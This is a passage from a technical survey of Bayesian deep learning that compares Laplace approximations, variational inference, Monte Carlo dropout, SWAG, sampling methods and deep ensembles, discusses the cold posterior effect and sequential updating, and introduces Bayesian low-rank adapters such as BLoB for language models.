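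Daxberger and colleagues tested how well the uncertainty of a network trained on CIFAR-10 distinguishes images from other datasets. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that the network is less certain about a randomly chosen foreign image than about a randomly chosen familiar one. The Laplace approximation made the network less overconfident on foreign images but hardly better at telling them apart from familiar ones. The ordinary network had an average confidence of 76.1% on foreign images and an AUROC of 92.1%, compared with 69.0% and 92.2% for the default Laplace approximation and 55.7% and 92.4% for a variant chosen for robustness. Deep ensembles reached an AUROC of 94.0%. On five datasets with realistic shifts, such as tumour images from hospitals absent from the training data, the Laplace approximation was much better calibrated than the ordinary network and competitive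 with temperature scaling.

### Two objections to the Gaussian

A Gaussian around one solution contains no information about the others. If a second low point in the loss gives different predictions, the approximation leaves those predictions out, even if H is exact. Daxberger and colleagues accept that the method is local, but they take their experiments to suggest that using a single region may be less limiting in practice than it seems.

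The Gaussian also depends on how the model is parameterized. In the logistic example, let φ = e^θ, the odds of label 1 at x = 1. Each θ corresponds to exactly one φ, so both versions describe the same models. The exact posterior makes the same predictions with either, but the Laplace approximation does not. The change of variable stretches some parts of the axis more than others and thins out the probability density there, which moves its peak. The peak for φ is at 1, where label 1 has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.624. The curvature at the peak is 2, so the Gaussian for φ has a variance of 0.5 and puts about 8% of its probability on negative odds, which are impossible. Changing only the units doesn't cause this problem, because the Gaussian stretches along with the axis.

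Wilson (2019), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, points out that the choice of parameterisation also affects weight decay and optimisation, so the problem isn't unique to Bayesian methods. He adds that if the prior is nearly flat, the exact average weights each network by how well its function fits the data, however the network is parameterised. This argument supports averaging in principle but doesn't help someone choose between two Laplace approximations that disagree.

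### Fitting the distribution by optimisation

Variational inference picks a family of simple distributions q(θ) and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over weights drawn from q, of log q(θ) − log p(θ | D). It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The definition contains the unknown posterior, but Bayes' theorem can replace it:

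KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)) = E_q[ log q(θ) − log p(θ) − log p(D | θ) ] + log p(D).

Rearranging gives

log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)) } + KL(q ‖ p(θ | D)).

The last term can't be negative, so the expression in braces is never larger than log p(D). It is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, and this doesn't require knowing p(D). The first part of the bound rewards distributions whose weights fit the data, and the second penalises those that differ from the prior.

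In the logistic example, log p(D) is −2.839. Under the Laplace Gaussian, the average log-likelihood is −2.624 and the divergence from the prior is 0.217, so the lower bound on log p(D) is −2.841. The gap of 0.002 is the Gaussian's divergence from the exact posterior. Variational inference could reduce this gap slightly by adjusting the mean and variance.

A deep network needs a way to find the gradient of an average when the distribution behind the average is itself changing. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, do this with the reparameterisation trick, in an algorithm they call Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has a Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation s. The algorithm draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian and sets

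θ = μ + sε, with s = log(1 + e^ρ),

where ρ is a free parameter and the formula keeps s positive. It then runs the network with these weights, computes log q(θ) − log p(θ) − log p(D | θ), and adjusts μ and ρ to reduce it. Since the randomness comes from ε, which doesn't depend on μ or ρ, the ordinary rules of calculus apply. With μ = 0.5, s = 0.7 and ε = −1, the weight is −0.2. Increasing μ by 0.01 raises the weight by 0.01, and increasing s by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. Ordinary backpropagation already computes the effect of the weight on the loss, so the algorithm only has to scale and shift that result.

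Training usually goes through the data in small batches, so the penalty for straying from the prior has to be divided among them. Blundell and colleagues got good results by giving the first batch about half of the penalty, the next a quarter, and so on, so that the prior has more influence early in each pass and the data more influence later. They also tried learning the prior's settings during training, but got worse results. They think this happens because the prior has few parameters, so it quickly fits the poor initial weights and then slows the network's move away from them.

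The main weakness is the mean-field assumption, which treats the weights as independent. Suppose the true posterior for two weights is a Gaussian in which each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The closest pair of independent Gaussians has variances of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, the variance of that sum is 3.8 under the true posterior but 0.38 under the approximation. The KL divergence also rises sharply when q places probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly when q misses a region, so q tends to cover a single solution. Arbel and colleagues consider mean-field inference likely to underestimate uncertainty, and say that accurate variational inference needs tedious tuning. In Daxberger and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, mean-field inference reached an AUROC of 88.7%, lower than the ordinary network's.

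### Using the randomness of ordinary training

Two popular methods get their distribution from randomness already present in training. Dropout, which is commonly used to reduce overfitting, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network T times with different units switched off, and averages the results. The variation between runs is the measure of uncertainty.

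As Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed, this has a Bayesian interpretation. Random switching amounts to a distribution over weight matrices,

W = M · diag(z), with each zⱼ equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise,

where M holds the learned weights. They proved that training with dropout and weight decay approximately maximises the ELBO for this distribution. The posterior it approximates belongs to a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks random functions in layers. One of their tests used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa. Far beyond the training period, a network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted a senseless value. With Monte Carlo dropout the prediction was still senseless, but the variation between runs was large enough to show that nobody should rely on it.

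Critics doubt that this variation measures what a posterior would. A learned weight of 2 that is kept with probability 0.9 has a variance of 2² × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. A posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, but here the designer fixes the probability in advance, so more data can change the variance only by changing the learned weight. Arbel and colleagues cite work showing that the approximate posterior can be overconfident, and they judge that the method cannot provide valid posterior uncertainty, even though it detects some unfamiliar inputs.

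SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian, relies on the randomness of the batches. Because each training step uses a different small batch, the weights keep wandering after the loss has levelled off. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, record the weights along this path and fit a Gaussian to them. Its mean is the average of the recorded weights, θ_SWA. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), a paper on modelling the forces between atoms, writes the distribution as

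N( θ_SWA, ½ Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank ).

Σ_diag holds each weight's variance along the path, which is the average of its squares minus the square of its average. If a weight takes the values 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, its average is 1.2 and its entry in Σ_diag is 0.027. Σ_low-rank comes from how the last K recorded networks deviate from the average, so it captures the main directions in which weights move together.

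Maddox and colleagues report that the fitted Gaussian approximates the shape of the true posterior. But the path also depends on the step size, since larger steps scatter the weights more widely even when the data and the prior stay the same. SWAG is also no less local than the Laplace approximation, because it too fits a single Gaussian.

### Drawing samples from the posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It moves through the space of weights step by step, under rules which ensure that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, the algorithm proposes a small random change from θ to θ′ and accepts it with probability

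min( 1, p(D | θ′) p(θ′) / [ p(D | θ) p(θ) ] ).

The unknown p(D) cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes better proposals by giving the weights a random push and letting them roll across the loss surface like a ball. This moves them far while keeping the chance of acceptance high.

Unlike the earlier methods, these are exact in the limit of infinitely many steps. But each step requires the gradient over the entire training set, and the early part of a run is useless because the chain hasn't yet reached the typical regions of the posterior. Researchers therefore mostly use long runs as a reference for testing faster methods.

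Stochastic-gradient sampling replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a batch. In the version that Arbel and colleagues trace to Welling and Teh (2011), each step is

θ ← θ − (η/2) ĝ + √η ε,

where ĝ is the estimated gradient of the loss summed over all the data, η is the step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. Without the last term this would be ordinary training. With exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, the noise would make the chain sample from the posterior. In practice the batches add noise of their own, with a variance of (η²/4)V if V is the variance of ĝ. For V = 100 and η = 0.01, that is a quarter of the variance of the deliberate noise. At η = 0.0001 it is a quarter of one per cent. The method therefore samples from a distribution that approaches the posterior as the steps shrink, but smaller steps also make the chain slower to explore.

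A chain can easily spend its whole run near one solution. Cyclical step-size schedules address this by alternating between large steps, which move the chain to another solution, and small steps, which sample around it. Arbel and colleagues report that sampling methods often achieve the best accuracy and negative log-likelihood, but need much more computation and storage than the Laplace approximation or variational inference.

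### Ensembles and the case for several solutions

The random starts of a deep ensemble can take its M members to several solutions, and the ensemble averages their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y | x, θ̂ₘ).

Wilson counts an ensemble as Bayesian because it approximates an integral over the weights using a few points, each of which fits the data well. Adding a second network from the same region often changes the average very little because its predictions are nearly the same, but a network from a different region may contribute something new. Wilson concludes that accurate prediction requires evaluating the posterior where it contributes most to the average, but doesn't require samples from the posterior or even a faithful approximation to it.

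Suppose, for example, that the posterior has two regions. Networks in the first give "frog" a probability of about 0.95 for some photograph, and those in the second give it 0.15. If each region holds half the posterior probability, the correct average is 0.55. An ensemble with one member from each region gives this average, while a thousand samples from the first region give 0.95. If the first region instead holds 90% of the probability, the correct average is 0.87, and the ensemble's 0.55 is much further off than the first region's 0.95.

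The objection to calling ensembles Bayesian rests mainly on the second case. Their members are optimised networks, and training from random starts doesn't produce them in proportion to their posterior probability. Training more members makes the average more stable but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the posterior predictive. Arbel and colleagues describe ensembles as a very rough Monte Carlo estimate, and mention a modified version that pushes the members apart during training and does converge to the posterior.

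Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, compared an ensemble of ten small networks with a very long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run, using about 1,200 training images of the handwritten digits 0 to 7. On misclassified digits, the epistemic part of the entropy averaged 0.055 for the ensemble and 0.41 for the long run. On correctly classified digits, it averaged 0.010 and 0.097. The ensemble's members thus disagreed far less than networks sampled from the posterior. But average epistemic entropy was 5.5 times as high on wrong answers as on right ones for the ensemble, and 4.2 times as high for the long run, so someone using the ensemble to separate wrong answers from right ones can set a lower threshold.

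According to Arbel and colleagues, ensembles typically outperform carefully designed Bayesian approximations. The usual explanation, which Wilson gives, is that solutions from different regions differ more in the functions they compute than solutions from the same region. He admits that ensembles use more computing in this comparison, since each member requires a complete training run, and that methods which stay in one region may be preferable with equal computing. Whether the exact posterior predicts well is a separate question that takes much more sampling to answer.

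### Costs, and recent attempts to lower them

Daxberger and colleagues timed several methods against a single ordinary network. Deep ensembles, variational inference and a cyclical stochastic-gradient sampler took two to five times as long to train and to make predictions, while the last-layer Laplace approximation added almost no time. The table lists the reasons.

| Method | Training | Prediction |
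|---|---|---|
| Laplace, last layer | Ordinary training, then the curvature | About one pass |
| Variational inference, mean-field | Twice as many parameters, slower to converge | One pass per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Same as ordinary training with dropout | One pass per sample |
| SWAG | Almost twice ordinary training | Over ten times one network, with 30 samples |
| Deep ensemble | One full run per member | One pass per member |
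| Stochastic-gradient sampling | A long run that saves many networks | One pass per saved network |

Repeated passes add computation to every prediction. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a single pass that carries a mean and a variance through each layer. At a ReLU unit, the method uses the slope at the mean, so an input with mean 2 and variance 1 passes through unchanged, while one with mean −2 and variance 1 comes out as exactly zero, even though it had a 2% chance of being positive. If the method also ignores correlations, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

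Li and colleagues tested their single-pass method on an image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with a Laplace approximation over some of its layers. Averaging 50 samples gave a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.520 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.4%. The single pass lowered these to 0.426 and 1.7%, with nearly the same accuracy. Part of this improvement may come from an extra scaling factor for the variance, which they fitted on validation data only for their own method. The method worked less well on the language model GPT-2. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same, its accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 66.5% for sampling and 72.0% for the linearised network.

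*laplax* (2025) makes it easier to start using Laplace approximations. The library adds them to already trained networks written in JAX, a programming framework popular in research.

Liang and colleagues try to reduce the time that proper sampling takes. They first train a network normally, then replace the prior with a narrower Gaussian centred on the trained weights. In their main tests, this Gaussian has a tenth of the original prior's variance. The sampler starts near a good solution and has less space to explore, and many chains can run in parallel on separate processors. Given about as much time as ordinary training takes, one of their samplers reached only 79.7% accuracy on the digit images with the original prior. It reached 92.2% with the narrower prior, and 93.3% with eight groups of chains in parallel. The ensemble of ten reached 92.4%, and the long reference run reached 93.6%.

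They also trained a small classifier to detect wrong answers and foreign images from each method's uncertainty scores. Its AUROC was 0.855 with the ensemble's scores, 0.824 with those from one group of chains and 0.884 with those from eight groups. The eight groups took no more wall-clock time than the ensemble, but they used many more processors, and each prediction required running eighty networks. The narrower prior uses the training data twice, once to set its centre and again in the likelihood, so even a perfect sampler would sample from a deliberately narrowed version of the original posterior.

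## Experiments that sample the posterior closely

When an approximate Bayesian method predicts badly, the cause may be the approximation or the posterior itself. To find out which, researchers have sampled the posteriors of small networks as accurately as they could, using far more computation than would be practical in a working system. Their results conflict. A 2020 study found that the posterior predicted worse than an ordinarily trained network. A 2021 study found that it predicted better than deep ensembles on data similar to the training data, but much worse than a single network on some corrupted images.

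### A sharpened posterior that predicted better

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They also trained a CNN-LSTM, which reads text in order, on 20,000 IMDB film reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable ones. Each weight had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The researchers used a stochastic-gradient sampler with cyclical step sizes to collect 27 samples of the image network's weights and 7 of the text network's, then averaged each network's predictions over its samples.

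They also varied the posterior temperature T, which enters the posterior as

p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−U(θ)/T), with U(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) − log p(θ).

At T = 1 this is Bayes' theorem. At T = 1/10 the exponent becomes −10U(θ), and

exp(−10U(θ)) = p(D | θ)¹⁰ × p(θ)¹⁰.

The first factor is the likelihood of a dataset that contains every example ten times. The second is a sharpened prior, since the tenth power of a Gaussian with variance 1 is proportional to a Gaussian with variance 1/10. A "cold" posterior, with T below 1, therefore treats the data as stronger evidence than they are. As T approaches 0, the posterior concentrates on the most probable weights, which are a point estimate. Posterior temperature is unrelated to temperature scaling, which does not change the weights.

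The one-weight model from the previous section shows the effect of cooling. At x = 10, the trained weight alone gave a probability of 0.994, and the Laplace approximation gave 0.749. At T = 1/10, the Gaussian's mean stays the same but its variance falls from 0.516 to 0.0516, and the probability rises to 0.948. Cooling has reversed most of the reduction in confidence that came from averaging, although the model still has only four training examples.

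For both networks, the average at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) improved markedly once T fell below 1/10. Even at T = 0.0001, the average did better than the single network, which had an accuracy of 92.2%. On the film reviews, the average predicted best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2.

The ordinary networks had some advantages. The text network began to overfit after about ten passes through the data, and Wenzel and colleagues reported its best test score from any pass, a choice that requires the test labels. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network penalized large weights at least a hundred times as strongly as the Gaussian prior implies. These differences affect the comparison with ordinary training, but they can't explain why a cold posterior did better than the posterior at T = 1.

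Other researchers had already used cold posteriors. Wenzel and colleagues list four papers that sampled at temperatures below 1, one of them because of a programming mistake. Papers on variational inference often multiplied the penalty for straying from the prior by a number λ smaller than 1. This sharpens the likelihood but not the prior, so λ = 1/10 is equivalent to counting the data ten times. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which Bayesian deep learning performed well at T = 1.

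### Checks on the sampler

A faulty sampler could produce the same pattern, so Wenzel and colleagues tested theirs in several ways. The sampler gives each weight a momentum, as if it were a moving particle. If the simulation is accurate, the average squared momentum (suitably scaled) must equal T, and so must the average product of each weight and the slope of U in that weight's direction. For a single weight with U = θ²/2, the slope is θ, so the product is θ², and its average is the variance T. Both networks passed these checks.

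Wenzel and colleagues then built a problem in which no temperature could do better on average than T = 1, because the model and prior were correct by construction. They drew small networks from the prior, used them to generate data, and sampled the posterior given those data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the sampler that needs less computation gave closely matching results, and both performed best at T = 1. On the real data, T below 1 was best at every batch size, so noise from small batches doesn't explain the effect by itself. They also concluded from a mathematical analysis that averaging over more networks would not remove the effect.

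A chain confined to one part of the posterior could still pass the temperature checks, because they test how the chain moves, not how much of the posterior it covers. The networks on which the two samplers agreed had only ten units per hidden layer. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) cites earlier work showing that regions of high posterior probability are often separated by regions of low probability, which are hard for a sampler to cross in finite time.

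Missing regions of the posterior is a disadvantage when those regions would have given different predictions. If two regions differ only in the order of the hidden units, they hold the same functions, and missing one changes no prediction. Kobialka et al. (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, argue that a sampler's tendency to stay local is therefore not inherently a disadvantage.

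### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with the full training set

In 2021, a group led by Pavel Izmailov applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to networks of this size and calculated every gradient from the whole training set, which removes the noise from small batches. This takes an enormous amount of computing. Even for a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, much shallower than ResNet-20, the experiments took several hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report in their follow-up, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*.

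The first study largely contradicted Wenzel and colleagues. Averaging over the posterior did better than both ordinary training and deep ensembles, and on CIFAR-10 the sampled ResNet-20 beat a single trained network by more than five percentage points. T = 1 was close to the best temperature. Changing the prior's width or its form (Gaussian, mixture of Gaussians or logistic) made little difference.

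This comparison didn't use data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. Augmentation usually makes ordinary networks more accurate, so the result doesn't show that the posterior would beat a network trained with all the standard techniques.

The study is also relevant to the dispute over whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Ensembles predicted well, but their predictions differed from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The difference was about as large as it was for a standard stochastic-gradient sampler, which is generally considered a Bayesian method.

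To test whether the chains had converged, Izmailov's group compared the variation between chains with the variation within each one. The ratio, called R̂, rises well above 1 if chains are stuck in different places. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% of those on the film reviews. It was also low for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were not all sampling the same distribution over weights.

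This weakens the claim to have sampled the exact posterior. A correct average has to count each region of weights in proportion to its probability. Chains that move quickly between regions but spend too little time in the largest ones could agree with one another and still share the same error. The temperature result is less vulnerable to this objection because it concerns predictions, on which chains from different starts mostly agreed, although those predictions could still share a bias.

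### Why corrupted images caused so much trouble

The Hamiltonian study found that averaging over the posterior worked surprisingly badly on changed inputs. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the average over sampled ResNet-20 networks was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single trained network. Bayesian averaging is often recommended for unfamiliar inputs, so the follow-up study investigated the cause.

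Izmailov and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on smaller networks and compared it with a single trained network and an ensemble of ten. The Bayesian average did better than the ensemble on clean CIFAR-10 images, but worse than even the single network on most kinds of corrupted images, especially noisy ones. On brightened or foggy images of handwritten digits, one version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while the ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. A convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate with Bayesian averaging than without it.

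The explanation involves pixels at the edges of the digit images that are black in every training example. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product with any weight is 0, and the training data provide no information about that weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for that weight equals its prior, so each sampled network gives it a random value. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the weight to 0, because only the penalty affects it.

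The two approaches behave identically as long as the edge pixels are zero. Suppose a corruption gives 100 of these pixels a value of 0.5, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. The pixels then add a random amount to a unit's input, with variance 100 × 0.5² = 25 and a standard deviation of 5. This can easily outweigh the digit's contribution. The ordinary network multiplies the same pixels by zero, so they don't affect its output.

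The problem extends beyond pixels that never change. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, write their contribution as

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂).

The last term is zero throughout training, so the data constrain only the sum of the two weights. In sampled networks, w₁ and w₂ differ by a random amount, which affects the output when x₁ and x₂ differ. Weight decay makes the two weights equal, so the last term is zero even then. Izmailov and colleagues argue that such linear dependencies among the inputs cause the fragility in general, and that many approximate methods avoid it.

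A Laplace approximation, for example, can avoid this problem if it predicts with the linearised network. The data add no curvature in these directions, so the Gaussian also keeps the prior's full variance there, but the average score is still the one from the trained weights. Confidence falls on the strange input, but the top-scoring answer mostly stays the same.

The accuracy figures also don't measure how well uncertainty flags errors. Random weights on the edge pixels should make sampled networks disagree, so the Bayesian average may at least assign low confidence to corrupted images. A user who sends low-confidence cases to a person might accept this, but they would be sending many images that an ordinary network classifies correctly.

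Cold posteriors at T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but did worse on brightened and striped digits, and on average gave no significant improvement. Heavy-tailed priors didn't help either. Izmailov and colleagues instead propose a prior with little variance in directions where the training images don't vary, and report better results on corrupted images. The choice of prior mattered a great deal for these images, even though changing its width or shape had hardly affected accuracy on familiar ones.

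Less exact methods can show the opposite trade-off. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that ensembles of Bayesian networks beat ordinary deep ensembles on out-of-distribution measures but lost to them on in-distribution data. So Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's failure on corrupted images doesn't mean every Bayesian method will fail on them.

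### Explanations for the cold posterior effect

The Hamiltonian study describes the effect as largely an artefact of data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues trained their image network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. With four pixels of padding on each side, 81 positions and two orientations are possible, which makes 162 versions. The usual formula still counts the photograph once. If all 162 versions were independent examples, the right correction to the likelihood would be a temperature of 1/162, or about 0.006. They are far from independent, so the justified temperature is much higher, but nobody knows by how much.

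Augmentation can't fully explain the cold posterior effect, because the text network used none and its best temperature was still well below 1. Wenzel and colleagues also tried a modified ResNet without augmentation or the other techniques that make the meaning of the likelihood unclear. The cold posterior still performed better, though they call that experiment slightly inconclusive. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 paper for the argument that the effect depends on network architecture and that augmentation doesn't account for it in every model.

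Curated labels could have a similar effect. Suppose three people label each photograph independently, and a photograph enters the dataset only if all three agree. If each person says "frog" with probability 0.8 and "truck" with probability 0.2, all three say "frog" with probability 0.512 and "truck" with probability 0.008. Among such photographs that enter the dataset, 98.5% have the label "frog". A model that treats each label as one person's opinion therefore greatly overestimates the noise in the labels. Raising the likelihood to the third power, which counts each label three times, corrects this.

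The argument's arithmetic is correct, but the evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that this isn't the main cause. Both studies used the same labels, yet Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed almost no cooling. Three annotators would also justify a likelihood temperature of only about 1/3, much higher than the temperatures that worked best for Wenzel and colleagues.

They suspected that the prior was at fault. When they drew ResNet-20 networks from it, each network assigned most of the training images to the same few classes, whatever the images showed, which few people would expect of an image classifier. Larger networks also needed lower temperatures. But the tests with smaller training sets, where the prior has more influence, gave mixed results. As the data shrank, the posterior at T = 1 held up better than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 but deteriorated faster on the film reviews. In the Hamiltonian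 study, changing the prior's width and shape had little effect, which also counts against a simple version of this explanation, although all of the priors tested were generic distributions over weights.

A rough calculation shows why larger networks might benefit from cooling. Near a bowl-shaped minimum of U, sampled networks have an average U that is dT/2 above the minimum, where d is the number of weights. With 100,000 weights and T = 1, the excess is 50,000, or one unit per CIFAR-10 training image. At T = 1/10, it is a tenth of a unit per image. Part of the excess comes from the prior term instead of the data, and averaging many networks can make up for the weakness of each. But a typical sample can still fit the data much worse than the trained network does, even when the sampler works perfectly.

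Inaccurate inference may also play a part in either study. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the sampler changed as well. The case for inaccurate inference is stronger with variational methods. In the previous section's example, two weights had a correlation of 0.9, and a mean-field approximation made the variance of their sum ten times too small. The same approximation gives the difference of the two weights a variance of 0.38, when the true variance is 0.2. It can therefore exaggerate the spread of some predictions, a possibility named in the title of *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026). When it does, cooling may simply offset the error.

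Finally, the likelihood or the whole model may be wrong. Wenzel and colleagues think the likelihood is probably not the cause, since ordinary training uses the same one and works well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary training only needs the best-scoring setting to be a good one, while Bayesian averaging also needs the likelihood to measure correctly how much worse the other settings are.

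The effect also appears outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) tested Bayesian networks in Q-learning, where a program learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward from each action. Across five temperatures and fifty random starts on a set of simple games, the networks played better at lower temperatures. The paper cites a proof that, under several conditions, tempering does not affect predictions when the sample is large enough, but a Q-learning program starts with very few observations. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) studies how tempering affects predictions in linear networks fitted by variational inference.

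So far, augmentation is the best-supported cause of the large effect on images, but no single explanation covers both the image results and the text network's. A good result from an approximate method at T = 0.01 is evidence that the method averages networks well, but it doesn't show that the networks have the spread Bayes' theorem prescribes.

### Updating as data arrive

Another way to test a Bayesian method is to give it the data in stages. Bayes' theorem implies that

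p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(D₂ | θ) p(θ | D₁),

provided that the two batches of data are independent once θ is known. The posterior from the first batch serves as the prior for the second, and the result is the same as if both had arrived together. The order doesn't matter, and the first batch keeps its full influence. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) define forgetting as a lack of consistency in a learner's predictions about future experience, and show that an exact Bayesian learner can adapt without it.

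Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, tested whether practical methods have these properties. They applied variational inference, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and stochastic-gradient sampling to artificial regression problems and real image classification. None of the methods updated consistently, and all of them lost information from old data when new data arrived.

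The methods also broke the subtler rule that predictions shouldn't change without new information. For example, after some coin tosses, a model might have a Beta(3, 2) distribution over the probability of heads, which gives heads a probability of 3/5. If the next toss is heads, the probability rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, it falls to 3/6. The average of these, weighted by the model's own prediction, is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. Updating on data sampled from the model's own predictions must therefore leave its prediction unchanged on average. According to the lay summary of *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, common methods can behave as if they had received new data when they hadn't.

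Sequential updating can fail even with better sampling. In *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on five small tasks, each requiring the network to separate two classes of points in a plane. A network with ten hidden units reached 100% accuracy when given the data for all five tasks at once. When the tasks came one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones fell.

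The weak point was turning the samples from one task into the prior for the next. The samples can't serve directly as a prior because the sampler needs a probability for every possible setting of the weights, so Kessler and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to them. The mixture reproduced the old task well but gave almost no probability to some settings that the next task needed. Later data can hardly raise the probability of a setting that the prior has almost excluded.

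Even exact Bayesian updating can produce poor predictions if the model is wrong. Kessler and colleagues considered a model that estimates one average from a stream of numbers. The first task provides 110 observations scattered around −1, and the second provides 110 around +1. An exact update ends near 0, which is a poor prediction for both tasks. With only 30 observations from the second task, the estimate would be about (30 − 110)/140 = −0.57. The update weights every observation correctly, but the model cannot represent two tasks with different averages.

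A posterior fitted once to a fixed dataset may still give good predictions. Pituk and colleagues' warning is about continual learning, transfer learning and active learning, where people use the model's uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. An engineer who updates an adapter every month and relies on last month's posterior to preserve what it learned would need to test separately whether this works.

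### From small networks to language models

The experiments on small networks show that a closer approximation to the posterior can improve predictions on familiar inputs and worsen them on changed ones. A language-model adapter could have the same weakness, because the argument about undetermined weights doesn't depend on network size. If the values entering a layer of width 4,096 vary in only 1,000 independent directions during fine-tuning, the data don't determine the adapter's response to the other 3,096. The digit-image experiments can't show whether new prompts move the values in those directions, or whether a given approximation keeps the prior's variance there.

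The evidence on priors applies less well to low-rank adapters. Wenzel and colleagues put a prior on every weight of an untrained network, so a typical draw was a useless classifier. An adapter prior centred on a zero correction instead describes something close to the pretrained model, which is already competent. The main explanation for cold posteriors on images, data augmentation, may not apply either, because the sentences in an ordinary fine-tuning set are not augmented. If sharpening the posterior or down-weighting the prior term also helps an adapter, the reason is probably different.

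The text network in these experiments was trained from scratch to assign one of two labels to inputs of at most 100 words. Its results are therefore weak evidence about uncertainty in a language model that is pretrained on a vast amount of text and then fine-tuned on a few thousand examples.

Low-rank adapters can have about as many uncertain weights as a network that has been sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. One of the digit networks that Izmailov and colleagues sampled had two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 269,000 weights, and rank-8 adapters on four 4,096 × 4,096 matrices have 262,144. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could in principle handle that many, but each sample requires many gradients, and each gradient would require running the entire fine-tuning set through all the frozen weights as well.

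## Learning the adapter's uncertainty during fine-tuning

A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty after the adapter has been trained, so that estimate can't affect the trained weights. If the adapter has overfitted, the Gaussian is still centred on the overfitted weights. Variational methods learn the centre and spread of a distribution over the adapter's weights together during training. They sample a slightly different adapter at each step, which favours weights that still work well after small changes. Nearly all the language-model results below come from multiple-choice questions.

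### BLoB: a Gaussian over one of the two matrices

BLoB, short for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, applies Bayes by Backprop to the adapter. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, give every entry of A its own Gaussian,

A_kj ~ N(M_kj, Ω_kj²),

where M holds the means and Ω the standard deviations. Training adjusts both. It also adjusts B, but B has a single value for each entry and no distribution. In the 4,096-wide layer at rank 8, Ω adds 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers to the adapter's 65,536.

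B has no noise because LoRA starts it at zero, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged at first. Suppose instead that an entry of B had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the matching entry of A were 0.5. Their product would be zero on average but typically about 0.05 in size, so each early training step would start with a different random change to the model. Averaging out these changes would take too many samples per step to be practical. When B is exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the value of A, and the noise in A affects the model only gradually as B grows.

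Wang and colleagues tried making both matrices random. With the same starting noise on each, training failed on all six datasets. It worked once they shrank B's noise parameters a hundredfold. Accuracy was then slightly higher than BLoB's on four datasets, but the negative log-likelihood (NLL) was worse on all six. Adding noise to B also doubles the extra memory.

A random A makes the full weights random too:

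W_ij = W₀,ij + Σₖ B_ik A_kj.

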